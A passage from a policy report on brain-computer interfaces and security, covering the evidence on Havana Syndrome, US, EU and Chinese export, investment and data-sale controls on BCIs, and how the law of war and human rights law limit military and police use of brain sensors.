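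Medical studies disagree about whether the patients have brain injuries. *Clinical presentation and engagement with a cognitive rehabilitation clinic* (Marshall, Sullivan and French, 2026) summarises the two main earlier results. A 2018 study of 24 people found abnormalities on tests of memory and thinking. A later study of 86 found no significant difference from a control group on such tests, although the patients reported more fatigue, depression and post-traumatic stress. NIH MRI scans also detected no brain injury. But doctors examined some NIH participants more than 1,400 days after their symptoms began, by which time signs of an injury might have faded.

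Marshall and colleagues describe 40 patients at Walter Reed, the US military hospital. Their overall scores on a cognitive test were normal, but the patients processed information more slowly than normal and had severe headaches. The study had no control group, and doctors still have no agreed diagnostic criteria or validated biological marker for the condition. The results can help with treatment but cannot show whether anyone attacked these patients.

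The official view of Havana Syndrome has changed, but no new explanation has replaced the old one. In 2022 an intelligence panel found that pulsed electromagnetic energy could plausibly explain some cases. In 2023 the intelligence agencies judged it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible, and most of them still held that view in January 2025. According to CBS News' *Device that may be tied to Havana Syndrome*, two agencies saw a "roughly even chance" that an adversary had developed a device able to cause harm, but they did not link it to the reported cases.

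Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, withdrew both assessments in June 2026. Lillis reports in *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about ‘Havana Syndrome’* that Gabbard's office said the assessments left out relevant intelligence and relied on an ethically flawed medical study. The withdrawal removed the official finding that an attack was very unlikely, but did not replace it with a finding that one had happened.

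On 8 December 2026, Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee published the results of a long investigation. They accused the CIA of playing down university research that pointed to brain injuries and of pressing doctors to change diagnoses, according to *"Ray guns," Salem witch trials and a mocking happy hour* (Scribner, 2026). Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, disputed some of the findings but agreed that officers had been mistreated. The investigators did not establish a cause or a culprit. The committee repeated its call for an honest process to find the causes in its announcement, *Chairman Crawford & House Intelligence Committee Release Unclassified Investigative Report* (Byers, 2026). Evidence that the CIA handled the cases badly makes its earlier reassurances less credible, but it is not evidence of an attack.

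The strongest new lead is a device that American agents reportedly bought in 2024. CBS News' *U.S. military tested device that may be tied to Havana Syndrome*, broadcast in March 2026, relied on confidential sources who said the agents paid a Russian criminal network about $15 million for it. The sources described a portable machine that emits pulsed microwaves, has a range of several hundred feet and can reach people through windows and interior walls. They also said military tests on rats and sheep had caused injuries like those in the patients.

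If that is accurate, it undermines the old argument that such a weapon would have to be as big as a truck. But the reporters did not see the device, and the government has not published the animal results, so outsiders cannot check the dose, the control animals or how closely the injuries matched. Investigators would also need to show that such a device was near particular victims when they fell ill. The sources described classified videos of people suddenly clutching their heads or collapsing, which could help, but such videos do not show what caused the symptoms.

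| Claim | Where it comes from | Strength of the public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The PLA is interested in weapons that affect the brain | He Fuchu's 2017 forecast and later PLA writing | Strong |
| China has a working "brain-control" weapon | Readings of the Commerce Department's 2021 notice | Very weak; the notice does not say so |
| China is developing a family of "NeuroStrike" weapons | The CCP Biothreats Initiative's reading of Chinese papers | Weak |
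| US officials have suffered real and sometimes disabling symptoms | Patients' reports from 2016, then medical studies | Strong |
| The US has a portable device that emits pulsed radio energy | Press reports from January 2026, citing several unnamed sources | Moderate |
| An adversary injured US officials with such a device | Victims, expert panels and unpublished animal tests | Weak to moderate for a few cases; weak for most |
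| A remote weapon can control what people think | Forecasts and speculation | None |

Even if confirmed, a microwave weapon would injure people rather than persuade them, so its main value for influence might be the fear it causes. A former CIA officer told CBS News that his family left a foreign posting months early because they feared an attack, and that colleagues cut their tours short or avoided certain countries. A hostile intelligence service could try to spread the same fear with rumours alone.

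## Which export and investment controls apply, and could they work?

The United States has considered export controls on brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) since 2018 but has not adopted any specific to them. It is closer to restricting investment. In October 2026 the Treasury Department proposed to ban Americans from most new private investment in Chinese companies that make BCIs, including simple EEG headsets. If the proposal takes effect unchanged, an American fund could not buy even a small stake in a private Chinese headset maker, but an American company could usually still sell its own headsets to that maker without a licence.

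### How a technology gets onto a control list

An export control requires a licence before listed goods, software or know-how go to a foreign country or person. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the country's main list of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Most entries include a technical limit, such as a minimum power or frequency. Items that fall under the Bureau's rules but match no entry are labelled EAR99, and companies can send most of these to most countries without a licence.

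The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Commerce Department to identify and control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's notice in the Federal Register (2021), officials must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether a control would limit its spread abroad. A control on BCIs would be unlikely to limit their spread, because Chinese and European companies already make them.

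Slides from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Brain Computer Interface Export Controls Conference* (2023) describe how the Bureau adds an item to its export control list. Officials study the item with its developers and other agencies, ask for public comments, and take a proposal to the international groups that coordinate export controls. If those groups agree, the Bureau publishes an entry with technical limits and reasons for control. A control has to cover specific hardware, software or technical information, so the Bureau cannot just list "brain-computer interfaces". By early 2023 the process had produced controls on narrow items such as certain microwave transistors and underwater microphones.

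### Eight years of consultation

In November 2018 the Bureau named BCIs as one of 14 broad areas in which it might identify technologies to control. About 13 of the replies dealt with BCIs, and most of those the Bureau later summarised were wary of controls. One respondent pointed out that the technology was already available in many countries. Another, from the aerospace sector, feared that broad controls would discourage companies from sharing information and wanted exceptions for work with allies. A third warned that research would move to countries without such rules, and cited the effect of earlier controls on American makers of commercial satellites. Several wanted the United States to impose controls only together with its allies.

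Companies that sell or use a technology have an interest in avoiding licence requirements. But outsiders can check the claim that the technology is available abroad, and it has become more accurate since 2018. China now has an approved implant on sale and the United States does not.

The Bureau returned to the subject in October 2021, when it asked the public twelve questions. It asked whether the United States led the field, what foreign companies already sold, and how AI would affect BCIs. It also asked whether software was improving faster than sensors, and whether controlling one would do more harm than controlling the other. Meta's later typing experiments partly answer this, because a better decoder helped much more when the sensor was good. Sensors are also easier to stop at a border than software is.

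The notice contained little evidence of a military advantage. The Bureau cited the RAND study by Binnendijk and colleagues on military uses, but that study did not test a device.

Patients featured prominently at the Bureau's conference in February 2023. Blair Casey of Team Gleason, a charity for people with ALS, argued that their quality of life would not improve without new tools such as BCIs. This is a strong reason to avoid delaying useful devices, but requiring a licence for exports to China would not directly keep an implant from an American patient.

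The indirect effects could be larger. Under US rules, showing controlled source code or technical information to a foreign national in an American laboratory counts as an export to that person's country. A control on decoding software could therefore require a laboratory in California to get a licence before sharing the code with a Chinese researcher, unless the work was ordinary research intended for publication. A control could also affect how American companies raise money. The committee that reviews foreign investment in them treats newly controlled emerging technologies as "critical", and some foreign investors in companies with those technologies would have to notify it in advance.

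Nearly four years after the conference, the Bureau has not published a control specific to BCIs. Judging by the slides, one reason is that a control list entry needs a technical limit, and nobody has proposed an obvious one.

### What the listing of China's military medical academy forbids

The Commerce Department can also restrict a customer rather than a product. On 16 December 2021, six days after the comment period on BCIs closed, it added China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its institutes to the Entity List, citing the "purported brain-control weaponry" discussed above. Anyone sending them an item covered by US export rules now needs a licence, and officials review applications under a presumption of denial. The requirement includes EAR99 items, so an ordinary EEG headset that could go freely to a civilian hospital in Beijing needs a licence if the buyer is one of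 the institutes.

The listing does not freeze the academy's money or stop Americans from buying its products. It also does not cover published research or open-source software, which fall outside US export rules. An institute that cannot order an American headset can therefore still download a published decoder and use it with a Chinese headset.

Putting an institution on the Entity List does not necessarily keep it out of BCI research. The Commerce Department listed China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in 2015 because of its work on supercomputers, but its researchers have kept publishing on BCIs. They might have published more, or better work, without the restriction.

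### Treasury's proposed ban on investment

The US Treasury's outbound investment programme started in January 2025 and covers Chinese work on semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. It requires investors to report some deals and bans others. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports that investors sent in about 100 notifications in the first 21 months. That number does not show how many investors dropped Chinese deals because of the rules.

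In December 2025 Congress gave the programme a basis in law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The act names five sectors, none of them biotechnology, but lets the Treasury Secretary add others after consulting Congress and the public. On 22 October 2026 Treasury proposed adding biotechnology, including BCIs.

The proposed ban covers companies that develop or produce BCIs. According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026), the definition includes "invasive, partially invasive, noninvasive and hybrid systems" that allow interaction between the brain and its environment, along with the associated software. It sets no minimum number of electrodes or level of accuracy, so a Chinese start-up that makes meditation headbands would face the same ban as one that makes a 1,000-channel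 implant.

The ban would also apply whatever the device is for. Inside BCI's *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment* (2026) contrasts this with the proposal's rule for quantum sensors, which bans investment only if the sensor is meant for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use. Investors in BCIs could not go ahead with a deal by reporting it.

This broad definition makes some devices hard to classify. A cochlear implant turns sound into signals for the auditory nerve, so it arguably lets the brain interact with its environment, although few engineers would call it a BCI. A hospital EEG machine that only displays a trace for a neurologist may fall outside the definition, but adding software that lets the patient move a cursor with the same recording would bring the machine within it. Muscle-sensing wristbands are probably outside, even though they compete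 with EEG for controlling machines.

Removing BCIs from the biotechnology list might change less than their makers hope, because Treasury also wants to ban investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system. In *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*, Rhodium Group interprets Treasury's definition of an AI system as covering anything that runs on an AI model, including agents, robots and drones. Modern BCI decoders are neural networks, so a Chinese company that trains its own would probably fall under the AI ban.

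### Who could still invest

The rules would bind American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised in the United States and anyone in the country. They would also bar an American executive at a foreign company from approving a deal that Americans could not make themselves. The ban would cover purchases of shares, loans that can turn into shares, joint ventures and new operations in China.

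The ban can also cover companies outside China. Suppose a Singapore company earns 60% of its revenue through a Chinese subsidiary that makes EEG headsets. Americans could not invest in either company. At 40%, they could invest in the Singapore parent, provided that it also stayed under the limits for income and costs and was not under Chinese ownership or control. Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) noted that the COINS Act left out a similar test found in the existing rules, but Treasury's proposal includes one.

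Several kinds of investment would remain legal. Inside BCI reports that Americans could buy publicly traded shares, as long as they did not gain unusual rights such as a board seat. A Chinese BCI company could therefore regain access to American money by listing in Hong Kong, though by then it would be past the early stage when investors' advice and contacts tend to matter most. Americans could also put up to $2 million into a foreign fund as passive partners, or more if the fund promised not to use their money for a banned deal, and they could still honor commitments they had already made.

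Accounts of the proposal differ on small deals. Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, write that the rule would apply only above $50,000. Inside BCI, which gives more detail, writes that this minimum applies only to deals that investors have to report. Since BCIs are in the banned category, a direct investment of $10,000 would still be illegal.

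The proposal generally doesn't cover licences and supply contracts because they are not investments. Liu (2026), in *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions*, describes this as a relief for drug companies, which often license Chinese medicines. The proposal would also let an American company license a Chinese electrode design or supply parts to a Chinese implant maker, subject to export rules. The ban would therefore restrict investment and the help that comes with it, but leave much of the direct trade in technology alone.

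### Treasury's reasons and the reaction

Treasury has not explained very clearly why BCIs need a complete ban. *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, quotes the risks that Treasury gives for biotechnology, which include the spread of biological weapons, harm to supply chains and "the development of brain-computer interfaces". Unlike the other two, the development of BCIs is an activity rather than a harm, and most of it in China is medical or commercial.

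Rhodium Group had expected Treasury to start by requiring investors to report most biotechnology deals, so that officials could learn about the risks before banning anything. That would have been a sensible approach for BCIs. A year of reports would show how much American money goes to Chinese implants and headsets, and whether the companies that make them also work for the PLA.

Most of the early public criticism concerned medicines. Gerrish (2026), a former deputy US trade representative, argues in *Trump can strengthen US biotech by getting restrictions right* that the ban would do little to slow China while cutting American companies off from Chinese experimental drugs. He notes that nearly half of the new molecules entering human trials in early 2025 came from Chinese companies. But one of his examples, Merck's cancer drug from Kelun-Biotech, began with a licence, and the proposal would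 generally still allow such licences. The Council for Innovation Promotion (C4IP, 2026), which campaigns for stronger patents, supports Treasury's security aims but fears unintended harm to American biotechnology.

These arguments apply only partly to BCIs. American companies do not depend on Chinese implants the way drug companies depend on Chinese molecules, so a ban would probably cost them less. But when Treasury asked the public how to target biotechnology restrictions, it asked nothing specific about BCIs, so officials are less likely to hear from headset makers or neurologists.

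Comments were due by 7 December 2026, and the COINS Act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. The current rules, which do not mention BCIs, apply until then. Treasury could still narrow the definition or add an end-use test like the one for quantum sensors.

### Controls outside the United States

Most Western export lists follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on which arms and dual-use goods to control. These controls have legal force only once each member writes them into national law, and the group's list has no entry for brain-computer interfaces. Adding one would require every member, including Russia, to agree. China is not a member and would not have to adopt the new control.

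The United States and some allies have started to avoid this obstacle by adopting matching national controls, as they did in 2024 for quantum computers and some equipment for making advanced chips. They could do the same for BCIs, but few countries can make the products covered by the 2024 controls, while many can make EEG headsets.

The European Union's dual-use regulation follows the Wassenaar list and adds some controls. A 2025 update added quantum computers and machines that make peptides, but not BCIs. The European Commission has also asked member states to review their companies' foreign investments in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology, but not neurotechnology. American pressure could change this. Rhodium Group expects Washington to push its trading partners towards rules like its own, partly because European companies could otherwise buy into Chinese biotechnology while American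 ones could not.

The EU regulation requires a licence for an unlisted cyber-surveillance item if authorities tell the exporter that the item may help a government carry out internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter who already knows of such a purpose must report it. But the regulation defines cyber-surveillance items as those specially designed for covert surveillance using data from information and telecommunication systems. That definition covers malware that copies a suspect's messages, but probably not an EEG cap that the suspect can see and feel.

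China has its own export licensing system and a separate catalogue of technologies that companies may not freely sell abroad. It has not announced a control specific to BCIs, but it could introduce one quickly. In August 2020, while ByteDance was under pressure to sell TikTok's American business, China added recommendation algorithms to the catalogue, which gave it a say in the sale. It could add a valuable BCI decoder in the same way.

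In 2020, China banned trade in wild animals after the COVID-19 outbreak and stopped exporting the research monkeys that American BCI researchers need. The ban had nothing to do with neurotechnology, but it contributed to the shortage that NSCEB describes. It may have affected American implant research more than any control aimed at BCIs has affected Chinese implant research.

### Limits on selling brain data

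A foreign company that cannot obtain a decoder might train its own if it can buy enough recordings. Since April 2025 the US Justice Department has barred Americans from selling large amounts of sensitive personal data to China, Russia and several other countries, or to companies and people linked to them. For health data, the ban applies to sales that cover more than 10,000 Americans in a year, even if the seller has removed their names. The rule has no separate category for neural data, but patients' EEG recordings would probably count as health data.

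The 10,000-person limit is poorly suited to brain decoders because it counts people rather than hours of recording. Meta needed only nine people to train Brain2Qwerty v2, and a Chinese company could legally buy long recordings of hundreds of Americans while staying far below the limit. Recordings used to identify people might count as biometric data, which has a limit of 1,000 people, but even that would allow such a purchase.

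The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024 forbids data brokers to sell sensitive information, including health data, to companies controlled by China or three other countries, and it applies to sales of any size. However, it defines a broker as someone who sells data that they did not collect directly from the person. A headband maker that sold its own customers' recordings could therefore fall outside the law, although it would still have to obey the Justice Department's rule.

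China has comparable limits. A company must pass a government security review before sending abroad sensitive personal information about 10,000 or more people in a year. For fewer people, it usually needs an approved form of contract or a certificate. These rules protect Chinese patients more from foreign companies than from their own government.

### One headset under each set of rules

Suppose an American company makes a 64-channel EEG headset with software that detects when a stroke patient is trying to move a hand. It sells one to a civilian hospital in China. A year later, a city police force there wants the same headset to test whether suspects recognise details of a crime.

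| Rule | Sale to the hospital | Sale to the police |
|---|---|---|
| US export list | No licence, because the headset is probably EAR99 | Probably no licence for the medical version; possibly one if the company adds recognition-test software |
| US Entity List | No licence unless the hospital is on the list | Licence required if the police force is on the list |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | No entry | No entry |
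| EU dual-use regulation, if the maker is European | No licence | Probably no licence, unless a member state imposes one on human rights or security grounds |
| Treasury's proposed investment rule | Sale allowed; joint venture to develop the software banned | The same |
| US limits on data sales | No effect on Chinese patients' data | No effect on Chinese suspects' data |
| China's data rules | Contract, certificate or security review if the hospital sends recordings to the maker | The same if the police send recordings abroad |

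The sale to the police is harder to assess. The US export list has an entry for police equipment that includes polygraphs and "psychological stress analysis equipment" but exempts biomedical recorders designed for use in medical facilities. The rehabilitation headset would probably qualify for that exemption, even if a police force bought it. The exemption would be much harder to claim if the company added software for a P300 recognition test and advertised it to detectives. But the entry does not mention EEG, so the company would be wise to ask the Bureau for a ruling.

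If the entry did apply, the sale would probably fail. A law Congress passed after the Tiananmen Square killings suspends licences to export police equipment to China unless the president makes an exception. A sale to police in many other countries would also need a licence, and officials would consider the risk of human rights abuse.

Whether a headset needs an export licence could depend more on which police force is buying it than on the headset itself. The Commerce Department put Xinjiang's police on the Entity List in 2019 for their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. An exporter would therefore need a licence to sell them even an EAR99 headset, but might not need one to sell the same headset to police elsewhere in China.

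The hospital could later sell its used headset to the police. US rules cover transfers within a foreign country, but an EAR99 item usually needs no new licence if the buyer is not on the Entity List. The police could then install recognition-test software written in China. Nobody would have broken US export law, and the American company might never find out.

The police could also avoid American rules by buying a Chinese headset. A control would then end American involvement in the test but would not stop the test.

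### Would controls help?

Supporters of investment limits argue that American investors bring advice, contacts and credibility as well as money, and that this support can help a young company that later works for an army. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up military technology "just as surely as technology transfer can". This is plausible for BCIs, since several founders of Chinese implant companies trained in the United States and still have contacts there.

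But China's BCI companies have many other investors. Even if Americans had supplied a tenth of the $1.08 billion in investment that Kovalev reports for the first half of 2026, a ban would have left about $970 million, and Chinese funds or local governments might have replaced the lost money. A ban would hurt more if American investors were better than others at choosing companies, but there is no public evidence on whether they are.

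An export control on parts would be hard to design. A 64-channel headset needs electrodes, amplifiers, chips that convert voltages into numbers, and a radio. Texas Instruments sells an eight-channel conversion chip that hobbyists also use in EEG kits, and eight of these are enough for the headset. Exporters could easily avoid a 64-channel limit by shipping two 32-channel units, and a much lower limit would cover devices that hospitals use every day.

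A limit on performance would be no easier to apply. A decoder's accuracy depends on the user, the task and the amount of training data, so customs officers could not test it as they might test a laser's power. Controls on high-end implants are more practical because fewer companies make them. But Chinese companies already make their own, and armies are unlikely to put implants in healthy soldiers.

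American export rules also weaken controls on components in medical products. They classify most devices designed for medical use as EAR99, even if the devices contain a part that would need a licence on its own. That spares hospitals a lot of paperwork, but a buyer could obtain a controlled part by buying a medical device that contains it.

Controlling the end use would avoid most of these problems. The United States could require a licence for any EEG device that an exporter knows is for interrogation, military use or mass surveillance, without restricting sales to civilian hospitals. Treasury could narrow its investment ban in a similar way. But the authorities would have to rely on what buyers tell sellers. The PLA's 301 Hospital, for example, could honestly order a headset for stroke patients and later use it to study pilots.

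The risk to allied research is greatest if the United States acts alone. A European laboratory that built an American part into its device might need American permission to sell that device to a third country. It could avoid this by buying a Swiss or Korean part instead. European satellite makers responded to American controls similarly, by designing satellites without restricted American components. Europe and the United States share patients' data, code and equipment in this field, so the harm from such a separation could outweigh the benefit of any delay in China, where most BCI research already has no foreign co-authors.

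The evidence therefore favours requiring licences only for sales to police, intelligence and military customers over a ban on whole categories of BCI. Neither approach would stop China from developing its own headsets. Narrow licensing could keep American and European companies from supplying interrogation rooms or army laboratories, without restricting sales to rehabilitation clinics. Even this would work only if the rules also covered resale by the first buyer.

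## Which laws and norms limit military and police use?

Export rules limit who can buy brain sensors, and the law of war and human rights law limit how buyers can use them. Older rules forbid some of the most feared uses, such as forcing a prisoner of war to take a brain test, even though no weapons treaty mentions brain-computer interfaces. These rules protect soldiers much less from monitoring by their own commanders, and most newer laws on neural data do not cover armed forces or intelligence agencies.

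### When a state has to review a brain interface

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a state party that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out its own review and does not have to publish the result. China is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of new weapons. *Merging man and machine* (Koecke, 2025) adds that the duty is arguably customary law, which would extend it to states outside the treaty.

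A BCI that fires a gun clearly needs a review and a headset that only tracks a pilot's fatigue probably does not, but some uses fall in between. Gielas (2025), in *Warfare at the speed of thought*, suggests that a passive BCI could detect when a soldier is overloaded and pass a decision to a calmer soldier, which might protect civilians. The system itself would injure nobody, but it would change who decides on an attack, so there is a good case for reviewing it as a method of warfare.

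The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, published Koecke's work in its journal and Gielas's on its blog. Neither is an official ICRC position. *The Law on Brain Technologies in Warfare* (Boothby, 2026), a book by a retired British air commodore, is the fullest treatment. It sets out the positions of states and international bodies and assesses the legal implications of future systems.

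### Is the soldier part of the weapon?

Koecke argues that a soldier with an implant is not a weapon, because a weapon is an instrument and the soldier still decides what to do. Even if someone fused a gun to a soldier's hand, only the gun would be a weapon. But she defines a weapon system as everything a weapon needs to work. An enemy who captures a rifle can fire it, whereas a gun controlled through an implant works only with its operator's brain. She concludes that the operator is both a combatant and part of a "means of warfare", which brings the whole arrangement under Article 36.

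Other lawyers distinguish between implanted and external devices. The Federmann Cyber Security Center's *No More Humans?* quotes the view that implanted electrodes make the soldier part of the weapon system because the two are hard to separate, but it argues that the techniques are too varied for such a simple division. Gielas worries that soldiers with implants could lose legal protections if governments come to see them as components or "platforms". Koecke thinks they would keep their combatant status because they keep their freedom of action.

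Koecke's test has a weakness because a gun with a fingerprint lock also works only for its owner, and nobody would call the owner a component. A state can avoid this problem by reviewing the decoder, the software and the gun together, without classifying the person. Reviewers would have everything they need to test, and the review would give nobody a reason to treat a soldier as equipment.

### Firing before the soldier is aware of the target

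Koecke compares two ways of controlling a machine gun on an uncrewed vehicle. With an active BCI, the soldier looks around through a camera, chooses a target and imagines pressing a button. She considers this lawful because the soldier can hesitate and look again, as with any remote-controlled gun. Her conclusion depends on the decoder rarely mistaking another thought for the command, which a review would have to check.

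With what she calls a reactive BCI, the soldier would see a new image every 200 to 500 milliseconds, and the gun would fire when the soldier's brain responded to a target. The brain responds before the soldier is aware of recognising anything, so the soldier cannot foresee or stop a particular shot. This conflicts with two basic rules, distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires attackers to direct their fire only at fighters and other military targets. Proportionality forbids attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

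Lawyers disagree about why the reactive version fails. Koecke cites Gregor Noll, who argues that weighing proportionality requires reasoning in language, so a subconscious response can never satisfy the law. She finds this too strict, since soldiers under fire do not put every decision into words. She objects instead that the soldier has no veto. The law requires feasible precautions, and an obvious one is to let the soldier decide consciously, even if tests showed that their first responses usually matched their later judgement.

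An army might reply that it needs the speed. Koecke answers that a ban would slow both sides equally, and that a side that speeds up the fighting cannot use the pace as an excuse. The claim that both sides would slow equally is weak because an enemy could break the ban or use an autonomous weapon that does not rely on a human brain.

However, ordinary error rates lead to the same conclusion. At the speeds Koecke describes, a soldier would see 120 to 300 images a minute. If the decoder wrongly detected a target in just 1% of them, the gun would fire at the wrong thing one to three times a minute. Engineers could restore the soldier's veto by delaying each shot by a second or two, but that would give up the speed that was the reason for using the brain signal. A reactive BCI that only marks images for an analyst to check is much easier to defend, because a person still makes the decision.

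### Who answers for an unlawful strike?

If a drone under BCI control killed a family, investigators would have to establish whether the pilot meant to attack, the decoder misread the pilot, or an AI copilot changed the choice. Gielas argues that the decoder makes intent harder to establish than with conventional weapons, particularly if the system responds to brain activity the soldier is unaware of. Lloyd and Lambert (2026), in *Neurotechnology & the law*, see "profound gaps" in the rules on responsibility.

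The gap in accountability is mainly in criminal law. The war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, so a pilot whose brain signals the decoder misread would normally not be guilty. A commander who knew that the system often fired by mistake and used it anyway might be guilty, though lawyers disagree about how much risk a commander must knowingly take for it to be a crime. Additional Protocol I makes the state responsible for everything its armed forces do, and the state may owe compensation whatever the pilot intended.

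*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) calls for rules on autonomous weapons that go beyond individual human intent. Similar rules would help with BCIs. For example, they could hold a state or manufacturer liable for a decoder's known error rate without requiring a court to determine what the pilot was thinking.

Gielas suggests that a passive BCI's log of a soldier's stress and workload could help investigators distinguish an honest mistake from misconduct. But workload classifiers are still too inaccurate for this, and high workload would not show what the soldier intended. A record of the decoder's output, the copilot's probabilities and any physical switch the pilot pressed would be better evidence and would reveal much less about the pilot's mental state.

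### Captured soldiers with implants

Soldiers who have surrendered or fallen into enemy hands are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. Nobody may attack them as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Lubell and Al-Khateeb (2022), in *Cyborg Soldiers*, consider a prisoner whose implant can still transmit information or launch a strike. A prisoner who deliberately ordered a strike would be committing a hostile act, but it is much harder to say that of one whose implant sends out a location automatically.

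Captors may confiscate military equipment, including a headset, but they cannot treat an implant the same way because Additional Protocol I forbids medical procedures that a prisoner's health does not require and lets prisoners refuse surgery. Captors could instead block the implant's radio link, for example by holding the prisoner in a shielded room. Switching the implant off would be riskier if it also controlled an artificial limb or prevented seizures.

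Mantellassi and Madziwa warn that a cyberattack on implants could have unpredictable and excessively injurious physical effects on users, and could affect soldiers who are not taking part in the fighting. The law of war protects the wounded and bans weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. An attack that disabled every implant of one model could therefore be unlawful if some users were hospital patients, even if others were flying drones.

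The Geneva Conventions also limit interrogation. The third convention bars torture and "any other form of coercion" to obtain information from prisoners of war, and the fourth has a similar rule for civilians in enemy hands. Holding a prisoner down to fit an EEG cap would almost certainly break these rules. The *Emerging Technologies* page of the Lieber Institute, a law of war centre at the US Military Academy, lists a post on "brain fingerprinting" of detainees, from the institute's series on Boothby's book, and a separate post on BCI-assisted interrogation under the fourth convention.

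The legality of a hidden sensor would be harder to judge. Interrogators are allowed to deceive prisoners, and a recording that a prisoner never notices is not obviously coercion. A lawyer could still argue that such a recording violates the duty to respect prisoners' persons and honour, but no court has settled the question.

### What the weapons conventions leave out

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs, toxins and other biological agents that have no peaceful justification, along with equipment for delivering them in war. A virus designed to damage an enemy's neurons would clearly violate it. It is less clear whether the ban would cover the virus that Rice University planned to use in DARPA's N3 programme to make a soldier's own neurons easier to read. That virus would not be meant to harm the soldier, but a state might struggle to call its purpose "peaceful" if the neural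 interface controlled weapons. The convention has no inspectors to examine such a programme.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 covers any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people through its "chemical action on life processes". This includes drugs that act on the brain, but the convention lets states use some toxic chemicals for law enforcement. Russia showed the danger in 2002, when its forces pumped an aerosol containing powerful opioids into a Moscow theatre to end a siege. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the aerosol.

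In December 2021 the convention's members voted 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, that using aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement. The decision, which Russia opposed, closed much of the loophole, but it covers only aerosols. It doesn't apply to a police officer who injects a suspect with a "truth serum", though human rights law still does.

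An electrical, magnetic or ultrasonic stimulator probably falls outside both conventions because it delivers energy rather than a chemical or biological agent, even though it changes the brain's chemistry. The same reasoning applies to the microwave weapons alleged to have caused Havana syndrome. Battelle's injectable nanoparticles are a less clear case. They are a substance, but they are meant to act on neurons electrically, and lawyers could argue about whether that counts as "chemical action".

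Devices that the conventions do not cover are still subject to other laws. In war, they must meet the rules on distinction, proportionality and unnecessary suffering. In peacetime, a host country would violate its duty to protect diplomats if its own agents secretly attacked one with such a device. But there is no ban on making or stockpiling these devices, and no one has the power to inspect for them.

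### Human rights treaties and police interrogation

The widely ratified UN Convention against Torture already restricts what police can do with a brain sensor. It bans torture without exception, even in war, but defines torture as involving severe pain or suffering, which an EEG test does not normally cause. The Convention also bans cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, which has a lower threshold. In *Neurotechnologies and the Prevention of Torture*, a briefing for the Geneva Academy, Andrew (2025) calls for careful examination of neurotechnology in detention, interrogation and prisons.

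The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects privacy, freedom of thought and the right not to testify against oneself. China has signed but not ratified it. The covenant lets governments limit privacy by lawful and proportionate measures, but it does not let them limit freedom of thought. Few courts have had to decide what interferes with freedom of thought, so it is unclear whether scoring a person's fatigue would.

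The right against self-incrimination is also open to interpretation. India's Supreme Court held that it covers forced brain tests. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1966 that a forced blood test is physical evidence rather than testimony, but suggested in the same judgment that lie detector responses might be testimony. It has never decided whether a brain recording is physical evidence or testimony.

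UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants states to prohibit compulsory brain-based lie detection, decoding that claims to read thoughts or memories, and coercive neuromodulation in the justice system. His August 2026 report to the General Assembly, summarised in Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026), also recommends that suspects who agree to a test have an independent lawyer and be able to withdraw, and that independent scientists validate the method before a court considers the results.

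India's BEOS test would fail the last requirement because its maker keeps the method secret. Guterres's recommendations would also help suspects who consent because they fear a harsher interrogation, since courts would have to examine that consent closely. But the recommendations do not bind governments, and they concern justice systems rather than armies.

### Neural-data laws and their exemptions

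UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for strong protection of neural data, warns against using it to monitor workers' productivity, and advises against non-medical use of neurotechnology on children. The recommendation does not bind UNESCO's members, and the United States is due to leave the agency at the end of 2026. In April 2025, the UN Human Rights Council asked its advisory committee to draft guidelines on how existing human rights law applies to neurotechnology.

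Chile went further in 2021 by amending its constitution to require that the law protect brain activity and the information it yields. Guido Girardi, who had promoted the change as a senator, later bought a headset from the American company Emotiv and sued over the storage of his recordings. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data and told the authorities to examine the device. The case shows that a court can enforce the protection against a foreign company, but not whether the protection would restrain the Chilean police or army.

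Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. The laws define neural data differently, which affects the products they cover. Colorado covers neural data only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, to identify a person, so its law may not apply to a company that infers mood without identifying anyone. California excludes information inferred from non-neural data, such as guesses about mental state based on heart rate or eye movement. Connecticut covers only data from the central nervous system, so its law probably doesn't apply to a wristband that records muscle activity.

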